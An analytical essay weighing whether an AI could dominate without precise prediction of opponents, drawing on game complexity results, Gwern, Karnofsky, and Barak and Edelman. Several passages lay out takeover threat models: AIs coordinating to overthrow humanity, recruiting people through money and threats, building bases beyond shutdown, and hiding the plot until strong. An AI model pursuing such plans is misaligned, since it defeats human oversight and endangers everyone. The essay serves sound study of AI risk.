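# Whether an AI Needs Fine-Grained Prediction to Achieve Strategic Dominance

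## What it means to predict an opponent, and why it is hard

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), strategic dominance means the ability of one agent to get its way reliably against all others combined, whatever they do. Writers disagree about whether a machine could ever have that ability, and part of the disagreement is about prediction. Other agents are hard to forecast and games of any depth are hard to solve, so some infer that even a very capable machine could not count on outmanoeuvring everybody else. Others think this doesn't follow, because winning does not depend on forecasts of that kind.

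A modern chess engine beats a novice in almost every game without knowing what the novice will play. It examines its own possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent finds the most damaging replies. The novice seldom finds them, so the line the engine calculated is usually wrong, but the engine recalculates from each new position and still wins. People who think that an AI could achieve dominance take this as a model for larger contests. Sceptics answer that chess has fixed rules, a visible board and a single opponent, and that a plan meant to run for years among governments and companies has none of these.

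### The terms of the dispute

Much of the confusion comes from using "prediction" to mean two different things. Fine-grained prediction is forecasting which action a particular opponent will take, often several steps ahead, such as that a certain chess novice will answer a check by moving his king when he could have blocked. Coarse prediction is knowing general tendencies, such as how often players of his strength leave a piece undefended. An opponent model is any representation of how an opponent chooses, and it can be fine-grained or coarse.

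The type of contest also matters. A two-sided contest, such as chess, has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses (game theorists call this two-player zero-sum). A many-sided contest has three or more players, or players with some interests in common, so alliances and bargains can matter. Most of politics and business is many-sided.

Two ways of choosing a strategy recur throughout the literature. The first is worst-case planning, or maximin, which means choosing the action with the best result if the opponent makes the most damaging reply. Suppose one action yields 3 whatever the opponent does, and another yields 10 against one reply and −5 against a different one. A worst-case planner chooses the first action. A player who could foresee the harmless reply would choose the second and get 10, so prediction can help even a player who can manage without it. The second way is to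 play an equilibrium strategy. Players are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each sign at random with equal probability.

Playing strength also needs a measure. The Elo rating, which chess federations use, is a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

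E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the engine Komodo's 2016 rating of 3358. The difference of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. The formula is itself a coarse prediction, because it forecasts results over many games but not the individual moves.

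### Solving the game outright

A player who has solved a game does not need to predict his opponent, because he knows who wins from every position with best play, and which move to make. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how the computation needed to solve chess grows with the size of the board. To study that growth, they generalized chess to an n-by-n board, with more pieces on larger boards. They allowed any starting position, dropped the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and asked whether White can force a win.

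That problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in the size of the input, and "complete" means that this problem is as hard as any in the class, because all of them reduce to it. Every possible algorithm for it therefore needs exponential time in the worst case. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, by Demaine and Hearn, points out that this is one of the few true lower bounds in complexity theory. Most results about hard problems depend on an unproved conjecture, usually that P differs from NP (roughly, that some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick method of solution). With the fifty-move rule back in force, a game can last only a polynomial number of moves, and the problem falls into PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved an exponential lower bound on the time needed for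 any problem in that class.

A large number of possible moves does not by itself make a game hard. Fraenkel made this point in a later note by comparing chess with nim, in which players take turns removing tokens from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last token wins. Nim of moderate size has more possible moves than chess, but its winning strategy is easy. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, adds them column by column without carrying, and moves so that every column comes to zero. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 already come to zero, so whoever has to move from there loses against correct play. Chess is hard because nobody has found a shortcut like this one, and for the n-by-n version Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that no efficient one exists.

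### Computing an equilibrium

If a game is too big to solve, or has several players with mixed interests, a player might still try to deduce what rational opponents will do by computing an equilibrium. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof uses a fixed-point theorem from topology to show that an equilibrium exists, but it gives no efficient way to find one.

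Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class called PPAD. This means it is exactly as hard as the following problem. Take a network of one-way roads in which every junction has at most one road in and at most one road out, and start at a junction with a road out and none in. The path from there must end somewhere, so a dead end exists. But the network has 2^n junctions, and the only guide to it is a short program that gives the neighbours of any one junction. Following the path can take exponentially many steps, and the question is whether some quicker method finds a dead end. The first proof covered games of four or more players, and others soon extended it to three. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, extended it to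 two, which surprised people in the field because two-player games have a simpler structure.

The result matters for prediction because economists use equilibria as forecasts. If no computer can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, there is little reason to expect the players to reach it. The evidence is weaker than for n-by-n chess, because nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms. Researchers believe no such algorithms exist largely because decades of attempts to find one have failed.

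The theorem also leaves out two-sided contests, for which linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, as Chen and colleagues note. This is consistent with n-by-n chess being two-sided and provably hard, because the two results measure the work against different descriptions of the game. Linear programming is fast relative to the full table of payoffs, which has one row for every complete strategy of one player and one column for every complete strategy of the other. In chess, a complete strategy assigns a move to every position, so the table is far too large to write out. The work is enormous relative to the rules of chess, which take up a page.

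### Learning from what an opponent does

A player who cannot deduce an opponent's behaviour can still try to learn it by observation. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games no learning rule makes this possible.

Foster and Young use the example of matching pennies. Two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. When the stake is a dollar, the equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and both players know this. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice-cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the coins show. Neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome, and they play day after day, seeing only each other's choices.

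Suppose the record leads A to expect tails from B. A wants to match, so A plays tails for certain. If B predicts well, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. The same problem arises whenever the forecasts lead both players to a definite choice, so if both are to forecast well, at least one must randomise. But a strictly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to him. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if his private tastes make heads and tails equally valuable at exactly that probability. If tastes are drawn from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero. Only finitely many forecasts can arise from the record at any date, so the probability that any of them ever makes B indifferent is also zero.

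That argument covers players who care only about the current round, and the harder part of the paper extends it to players who look ahead. The theorem applies to two-player games in which both players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium. The payoffs shift once by small random amounts before play begins, and each player sees only his own. Both players are perfectly rational, may discount the future at any rate, and learn only from observed actions. If the shifts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of his forecasts does not shrink to zero. Play also fails to settle near an equilibrium.

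To predict an opponent here, a player only has to get the opponent's probabilities for the next round roughly right, not call heads or tails correctly. The result is stronger than it first looks, because even this modest kind of prediction can fail. In other respects it is narrow. It requires both players to be perfectly rational, which no human or machine is. It shows only that at least one player will keep misjudging, so the other may forecast well. It also applies to the players and not to a spectator. Foster and Young observe that average behaviour may look quite regular from outside, with long-run frequencies close to the equilibrium, while the players go on misjudging one another from round to round. Coarse prediction can therefore succeed where fine-grained prediction fails. A player who cannot forecast can still always play fifty-fifty and lose next to nothing on average, a guarantee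 on which the proof itself relies.

### Fixed sizes, rough answers and ordinary cases

Complexity theorems describe how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, so they do not settle how hard a problem of one given size is. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, an online catalogue, lists ordinary chess as a finite game and attaches EXPTIME-completeness only to the n-by-n versions. Brute force has solved parts of ordinary chess. *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (Regan, 2010) describes databases built by Ken Thompson that give perfect play for positions with at most five pieces. The whole game may well require too much storage and time to solve this way, but the EXPTIME-completeness result does not imply that.

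Approximate answers are often much easier to find than exact ones. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a textbook hard problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that by 2007 was within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible. Approximation helps less with equilibria. Chen and colleagues proved that even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete to find if the permitted error must shrink in proportion to some inverse power of the game's size. For a fixed error ε, an older algorithm takes time of the order n^(O(log n/ε²)), where n measures the size of the game. That grows more slowly than an exponential, but with n at a thousand and ε at 0.1, log n/ε² is already in the hundreds, so the formula does not show that the algorithm is practical.

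Results for typical cases are also mixed. An algorithm can find an equilibrium of a two-player game with random payoffs in polynomial time. Real games are somewhat noisy, but that probably does not make them easy in general. Chen and colleagues showed that no algorithm can reliably solve hard games quickly after a little random noise is added to their payoffs, unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised solution. These theorems do not establish whether the contests that matter in the world resemble the random games or the hard ones.

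For this dispute, the biggest omission in all of these results is that they measure a player against perfection, while dominance depends on how one limited player does against other limited players. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, remarks that robots set on defeating humanity would not have to solve hard problems efficiently. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with rules of thumb that are imperfect but better than ours.

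If each further step of look-ahead doubles the work, a machine that is a million times faster can look only about twenty steps further ahead, because 2^20 is roughly a million. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the sceptical argument in a similar way: the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so it gains only slightly more, and the consequences stay small. The argument is weak where it assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger gains. In the Komodo example, if one ignores draws and treats 0.94 as the chance of winning a single game, the engine wins a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Small edges add up in chess because a narrow win counts as much as a crushing one and because each game starts from a level position. Whether they add up in the same way outside chess needs separate evidence.

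### The inference, premise by premise

People do draw conclusions about AI from theorems of this kind. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay by a veteran of Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues that hard problems surround any superintelligence just as they surround human beings. In its words, "the intractability results don't care how smart they are." The essay is mostly about problems like the travelling salesman and about cryptography, and it does not discuss the prediction of opponents. Applied to strategy, the same thought comes out roughly like this:

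1. An agent has strategic dominance only if it has strategies that win against all others combined.
2. An agent can find such strategies only by solving the game or by predicting what its opponents will do.
3. Solving games of realistic size is intractable.
4. Predicting capable opponents is intractable too, and sometimes impossible.
5. Therefore no agent can have strategic dominance.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The theorems give premises 3 and 4 some support, but less than people tend to assume, because they leave much open about fixed sizes, rough answers and opponents who are far from perfectly rational.

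Those who think a powerful agent can prevail without precise prediction can accept both of these premises and reject premise 2, that winning requires solving the game or predicting the opponent. The engine beats the novice without doing either. They also read premise 1 loosely, so that a strategy need not be unbeatable in theory if it reliably beats the rivals who actually exist.

Those who think long-range strategy needs prediction accept that the engine beats the novice, but deny that the example applies to plans that run over years without fixed rules. For such plans, they keep premise 2. They also accept premise 4, although often less because of computational complexity than because of chaos, the growth of small errors in a forecast until it is worthless. Their conclusion is usually narrower than the one above, since it allows for an agent that wins every short contest it enters.

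The argument that coalitions and defenders would prevent dominance does not depend on premises 2 to 4. Its proponents could agree that prediction is unnecessary for beating any single opponent and still think that dominance is out of reach, because premise 1 refers to "all others combined". An agent that defeats each rival separately might lose to several who join forces, or might need far more resources to attack than they need to defend.

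## The case that a powerful agent can prevail without precise prediction

Much of the case against premise 2 comes from a debate about whether hard problems would stop AI from changing the world very much, which is a slightly different question. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, answers people who think they would. One of them, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, points out that chemistry is still hard to compute, although computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. He expects the design of minds to be similar. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence wanted, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as its whole design team could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. (Twice the ability yields √2, or about 1.41, times the intelligence, and 1.41 is about 70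 per cent of 2.) Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, makes a looser version of the argument, saying that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work at that boundary will never run out of work.

Gwern fills in the gaps and gets eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as every problem whose answers are quick to check).
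2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger cases than the others do.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have small consequences in the long run.
6. So if an AI becomes the best agent, its long-run consequences are small.
7. If each AI has small consequences, so do all AIs together.
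8. So the arrival of AIs has small consequences in total.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks each of the first five is questionable or false. No opponent appears in any of the eight steps, but they bear on strategic dominance because predicting what a rival will do and planning against him are hard tasks, and a way around hard tasks in general might also work for these.

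### Ways round a hard problem

Hardness theorems cover algorithms that always give the exact answer in every case of a problem, however large, but agents rarely need all of that. A randomised algorithm may give a wrong answer, but after a few runs an error is less likely than a hardware fault. Many hard problems are also manageable in most cases that come up. For example, deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once is a textbook hard problem, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a planning program that solved a benchmark problem with 141.5 million conditions.

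A problem that is usually easy can be hard when an opponent chooses the case. The essay touches on this when it compares two sorting methods. Quicksort is usually faster than merge sort, but on some lists it takes time proportional to the square of their length, and an attacker who knows this can send a server those lists until it stalls. A strategist who relies on problems being easy on average runs the same risk from an opponent who looks for the hard ones. However, the opponent has to find them, and the same limits apply to that search.

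Gwern's most useful reply for strategy is that an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision doesn't need better vision if its owner puts white lines or barcodes on the floor. His longest example is the US National Security Agency, whose methods Edward Snowden's leaks exposed. Much encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but the agency had many ways to read messages without factoring them. It could intercept computers in the post and plant bugs in them, tap the private cables between data centres, get keys by legal order or break-in, and put back doors into software. Similarly, an agent that can't predict a rival's decision might be able to make the outcome the same whatever the rival decides. This is close to John von Neumann's idea of controlling whatever is too unstable to predict.

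*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, reaches the same conclusion. Its author expects some codes to defeat even a superintelligence, but argues that failing to crack the keys to someone's bitcoin wallet would matter little to a machine that could take the owner and his computer apart. A commenter objected that the world is chaotic, giving the example of how people will react to a plan when the planner doesn't know which of them will find out about it. The author answers such doubts by saying that a machine doesn't have to get everything right the first time, because it can experiment and will need far fewer trials than a human would. Experimenting works better on engineering problems than on people, who may shut the machine down after the first trial.

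Complexity classes also ignore constant factors such as hardware speed. How much speed helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times more computing power can handle problems a thousand times larger. If each extra step doubles the work, the same increase allows only about twenty more steps. So Gwern is right that better code and hardware can raise the manageable size tenfold or more for many problems, but where the work grows exponentially, the agent also needs a good approximation. As for Naam's 70 per cent figure, an AI that can copy itself already has an equally intelligent successor, with almost no effort. Naam also seems to hold computing power fixed at each round, although an agent that wants more intelligence can get more computers.

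Many of these replies rely on Aaronson's remark that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours. P≠NP would limit human brains as much as machines, so it has no bearing on which is stronger. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to mathematics in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*. He thinks robots will eventually overtake human mathematicians, and that P≠NP suggests only that they too will lack a general-purpose way to automate discovery.

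### Small edges that add up

In many contests, a small improvement in performance brings a large reward, contrary to the assumption in premise 4 that reward rises smoothly with performance. A horse that is faster by a fraction of a second wins the race, and a shipping firm that cut the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes would have a large advantage because profit margins in that business are only a few per cent.

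Gwern also compares brains. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it's hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron presumably added less intelligence than the one before, yet people still took control of the planet. They did so without forecasting what any single animal would do. But an AI's human rivals could form an alliance against it and copy its weapons, which animals never did to people.

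Gwern's illustration of compounding, against premise 5, is the hypothetical match between Komodo and Carlsen, whose ratings of 3358 and 2882 give the engine an expected score of about 0.94 in one game. Suppose that 0.94 is its chance of winning each game and that the games are independent. It wins a best-of-five match if it would lose no more than two of the five games, which has probability

0.94^5 + 5 × 0.94^4 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94^3 × 0.06^2 ≈ 0.734 + 0.234 + 0.030 = 0.998.

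Carlsen's chance falls from 6 per cent in one game to about 0.2 per cent in the match.

This ignores draws, which are common in chess. An expected score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88 per cent of games, draws 12 per cent and never loses. It would then fail to win a five-game match only if it drew every game, which has a probability of 0.12^5, or about one in 40,000. So leaving out draws overstates the engine's chance of winning a single game, but in this extreme case it understates its chance of winning the match. The assumption that games are independent is more doubtful, because a player who found a blind spot in the engine could try to exploit it in every game.

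The calculation also starts from an already large edge. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game wins a best-of-five match only about 59 per cent of the time, and needs a match of about a hundred games to reach 84 per cent. Small edges become decisive when there are many rounds and losing any one of them does not end the contest.

### Winning by numbers

Premise 7, that AIs with small individual consequences also have small consequences together, does not account for how easily software can be copied. Human society has to draw on millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more to produce a world champion at Go, whereas running another copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, takes only another computer.

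Holden Karnofsky builds an argument on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He first summarises the usual case, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI far more intelligent than people takes power through hacking, persuasion and invention. He then supposes instead that AIs can do everything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. He also assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He doesn't argue for this assumption in the essay, because he wants to explore what would happen if it were true.

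His estimate of their number adapts a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computation that such an AI would need by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation that trained the system could then run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

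and since a year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, that comes to roughly 300 million years. Whoever had trained the first system could therefore run some 300 million copies of it for a year each. This is between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, and Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions. He chose figures for a system that arrives early, around 2036, and says that Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger number.

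Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's models could do the work of about 7 million people on existing hardware, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch, a research organisation, put the models' output at about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day and used two methods to convert tokens into workers, then combined the results. The first method assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. The second is based on GPT-5, which typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

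OpenAI's hardware for running models could do around 10^25 FLOP a day, or 3.7 × 10^27 a year, so Karnofsky's 10^30 is about 270 times as much. Multiplying Epoch's estimate by 270 gives 1.9 billion workers, with an interval from about 110 million to 80 billion. Karnofsky's 300 million is towards the low end. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used a similar method and concluded that one developer's present hardware could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They assume that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

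*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a much higher estimate of the computation needed to run each copy. It takes the brain's computation as 10^15 FLOP per second, then raises the figure to at least 10^24 FLOP a year because the brain is unusually efficient. At that rate, Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP would run one million copies for a year, about half the number of people who work for the world's largest employer. *GATE* allows for an error of a factor of a hundred in either direction. The number of copies therefore depends mostly on how much computation it takes to run a system that nobody has built.

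Growth could make up for a low starting number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, based on a tenfold yearly increase in effective training computation and a 2.5-fold increase in the computation available for running models. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. If the 25-fold growth continued, it would close the 300-fold gap between Karnofsky's figure and *GATE*'s in under two years.

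Every one of these counts treats a copy as a replacement for a person. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 the organisation tried six models on its own real work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. Even if copies could replace people, their output might not grow in proportion to their number. Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers duplicate each other's work, and that some valuable research is hard to divide. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* collection, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work may cap what millions of virtual researchers achieve. Karnofsky's argument can withstand a good deal of such waste if there are hundreds of millions of copies, but not if there are only a million.

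### Three claims about prediction

The claim that a powerful agent can prevail without precise prediction can mean three things. The strongest version is that the agent does not need to predict its opponents' choices at all, because it has moves that work whatever they do. A weaker version is that coarse prediction is enough. The third is that the agent may well need to predict, perhaps in detail, but only has to do so better than its rivals.

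The chess engine that beats novices supports the boldest claim, at least where worst-case planning is possible. The closest example outside games is the remark about the bitcoin wallet in *10 quick takes about AGI*, because a machine that can take people apart has little need to know what they will decide. It does need to know what they can do, such as whether they can cut its power first. Opponents' abilities are usually easier to predict than their choices, but the boldest claim holds only if the machine can predict those abilities reliably.

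The AIs in Karnofsky's argument mostly need coarse prediction. They recruit human allies with money, threats and promises, and set up bases where nobody can switch them off. They have to judge roughly how often people accept such offers and how strong a base must be before governments hesitate to attack it. They don't need to predict which official will accept, because they can approach many. The early stage of the plan requires more precise prediction. Karnofsky says that if the plot becomes obvious before the AIs have a base, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. Until the AIs have a base, a good deal may depend on what particular people notice and when. Bostrom's version, as Karnofsky summarises it, includes an AI that never attempts a takeover people might detect and stop, which requires something close to fine-grained prediction.

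Aaronson's remark and most of *Complexity no Bar to AI* support the comparative claim. Heuristics better than ours would presumably include better ways of guessing what people will do. In one of Gwern's examples of a small edge, the ranking of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, changed as its neural network got slightly better at predicting the next move. That edge is in prediction, so the example can't show that prediction is unnecessary.

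Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. A proof that individuals are unpredictable in detail would not refute the claim that coarse prediction is enough, and that unpredictability would handicap the agent's rivals as well as the agent. The coarse claim would be weaker if the outcomes of long struggles depended on a few decisions by particular people, and the comparative claim would be weaker if better forecasters did not win more often. Showing that strategy always requires some prediction refutes only the boldest claim, which hardly anyone needs.

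### From better at each task to prevailing over everyone

Under either claim, being better at each task does not guarantee prevailing over everyone combined. The chess match illustrates part of the reason. A player can lose two games and still win a best-of-five match. If Komodo had to win every game, a 94 per cent chance in each would give it a 54 per cent chance of winning ten in a row and a 29 per cent chance of winning twenty. Playing more rounds therefore helps the stronger side if it has to win most of them, but hurts it if it has to win them all. A plan for world dominance could have either structure. If failed attempts do the agent little harm and go unnoticed, it can try again, and its advantage accumulates. If one visible failure would lead people to shut it down, it has to complete every dangerous step without a mistake.

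*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) maintains that AlphaZero would easily beat the entire human race playing chess as a team. Its authors would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one, provided the humans got no help from computers. With that help, the humans could sacrifice 90 games to learn how AlphaZero would reply, then use its own moves against it for 45 moves. The example appears under a heading about superintelligence not being omnipotence. Chess may be a poor guide to other conflicts, because a team of eight billion still has one set of pieces and one move at a time, so extra members add only advice. In a war or a trade dispute, every ally brings its own factories, territory and troops.

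Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, bases a theorem on a similar loophole. He calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, that human does not outperform it in any game, and experts never judge its play to be below average. His counterexample is the centipede game. Two players take turns to continue or stop, the pot grows each time someone continues, and whoever stops first gets the larger share. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn concludes that he should stop at once. In experiments, people overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity when the game is long, and they earn much more by doing so.

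An AI that usually stops at once therefore plays below the human average. If it often continues, a human opponent who can read its code can see when it is likely to stop, stop just before, and get more. Either way the AI fails the definition. Ismail's proof requires that the human can read the AI's strategy and respond perfectly, and that the AI cannot simulate the human brain. He notes that a superhuman AI may exist if the human has no access to its code. The definition is also stricter than dominance, because an agent can get the smaller share of a growing pot and still get its way wherever it cares to. But his result does count against a careless reading of "better at everything". The weaker player wins by predicting the stronger one, so an agent that doesn't need to predict others may still need to keep its own behavior unpredictable.

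The agent may also need a large lead over its rivals. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that becoming superintelligent would not by itself bring a decisive advantage, because slightly less intelligent rivals might be able to resist, and a small lead is usually not enough. Chan and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, also describe a wide margin, writing that existing checks on power work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others." They add that slow experiments, supply chains and the spread of the technology to other parties could keep even a very capable AI from converting its lead into power. Nobody seems to know how wide the margin would have to be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda motivated by fear of such outcomes, lists what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and how much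 intelligence it would require among its unanswered questions.

Karnofsky avoids much of this difficulty by treating all the AIs as one side. In his essay, "all of us combined" means all human beings, and he answers the objection about a balance of power by comparing the number of AIs with the number of people. If the AIs served different owners or had different goals, each group would also have to contend with the others, and no group would have all 300 million AIs.

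## The case that long-range strategy needs prediction, which runs out

Comparing AIs with people alone leaves out the AI systems that would still be working for people. Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, builds its case on this point. They expect AI to overtake people within decades in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a system far better than any human today in many fields at once. But they doubt that it would win a long struggle against people with good AI tools of their own, because they think long-range strategy depends on forecasts, and nobody can forecast well beyond some point in the future.

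### Short-term tools and long-term plans

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a chess game, a bridge design or a program that has to pass certain tests. Raising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently judge the strategy before carrying it out. "Long" refers to complexity and the number of people involved as well as time, so a chess engine that gives up its queen to win twenty moves later still has a short-term goal.

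A reader commented under the essay that scientists and engineers plan for the long run too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Good software engineers also plan a program's structure well in advance. If most jobs mix short-term and long-term goals, comparing engineers with executives is only a rough way to compare short horizons with long ones.

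The essay is about what it calls loss of control, in which AIs with their own goals destroy much or all of humanity. It argues that this requires two hypotheses to be true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so that a country or company using only short-term AI would fall far behind. The essay argues that the second is necessary because a hostile AI would have to defeat the humanity of its own time, which will have short-term AI to write its code and guard its networks.

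But Barak and Edelman acknowledge that the hostile AI could use short-term tools too. If both sides have equally good tools, neither gains an advantage from them, and the outcome depends on whether the AI is a better strategist than the people and on how fast each side can act. They say little about speed, so their argument depends mostly on their claim about strategy.

They illustrate that claim with two imaginary firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain a proposal by its measurable effect, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that has no short explanation, only a huge tree of moves and countermoves, and that works only if the firm sticks to it for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would trust such a strategy,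 or that the tree would be much use in such a noisy world. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman business intuition, but they saw no evidence for one in the successes of deep learning.

Chess is a discouraging precedent for the firm with the human at the top. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines alone. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now add nothing. They would have to answer that winning at chess is a short-term goal, and that human judgement keeps its value where nobody can check a plan in advance.

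### Why training might favour short horizons

Barak and Edelman also argue that the way developers train AI makes long-term goals harder to instil and less likely to appear by accident. Suppose a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. Its chance of reaching the reward is

(1 − p)^H.

With p at 5 per cent, that is about 36 per cent for 20 steps and 0.6 per cent for 100, so the system gets almost nothing to learn from when the horizon is long. AlphaZero got round this partly because chess has few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try something else, but a company can't return to the time before a merger and try a different one.

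They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. Most of what the systems can do would be fixed before anyone put them to work. A worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, by their estimate, and they expect future systems to train on about a trillion. (They equate this with 5 million years of a worker's reading, but their own figures give half a million.)

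They also argue that a system trained this way will not reliably acquire a long-term goal unless the goal goes along with doing well on the short-term objective. Their example is a text generator that writes "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions are bad predictions, but after about ten of them the next "blah" is very easy to predict. A system that maximized its total score would keep writing "blah" despite the early losses. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, did not do this, because OpenAI had trained it to predict each word separately.

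Critics replied that an AI that already had a long-term goal might do well on every short task so that training would not change the goal. Developers might also reward an agent for the predicted long-term consequences of an action, without waiting for the real ones. Edelman, commenting on a forum as benedelman, called this an interesting middle ground, though closer to a long-term agent. This approach would get around the shortage of rewards, but the agent could learn no more about the distant future than the predictions contained.

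### How far ahead better forecasters stay better

The essay's central claim is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. An elaborate model forecasts much better than a simple rule of thumb at short range, but its error rises with distance until it levels off at the simple rule's error. Weather forecasts behave like this, and Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts do too.

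Some of the best support comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study of political forecasting, in which highly educated experts made long-term forecasts no better than those of people who simply read newspapers. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with opposed views on how far to trust experts, who both attributed this to the difficulty of predicting the world rather than to the experts. They argued that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

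Tetlock's later work is less pessimistic about forecasting. His Good Judgment Project ran a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of events, such as Robert Mugabe ceasing to be president of Zimbabwe by a given date. The project measured accuracy by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question adds up the squared errors on both answers. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 2. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

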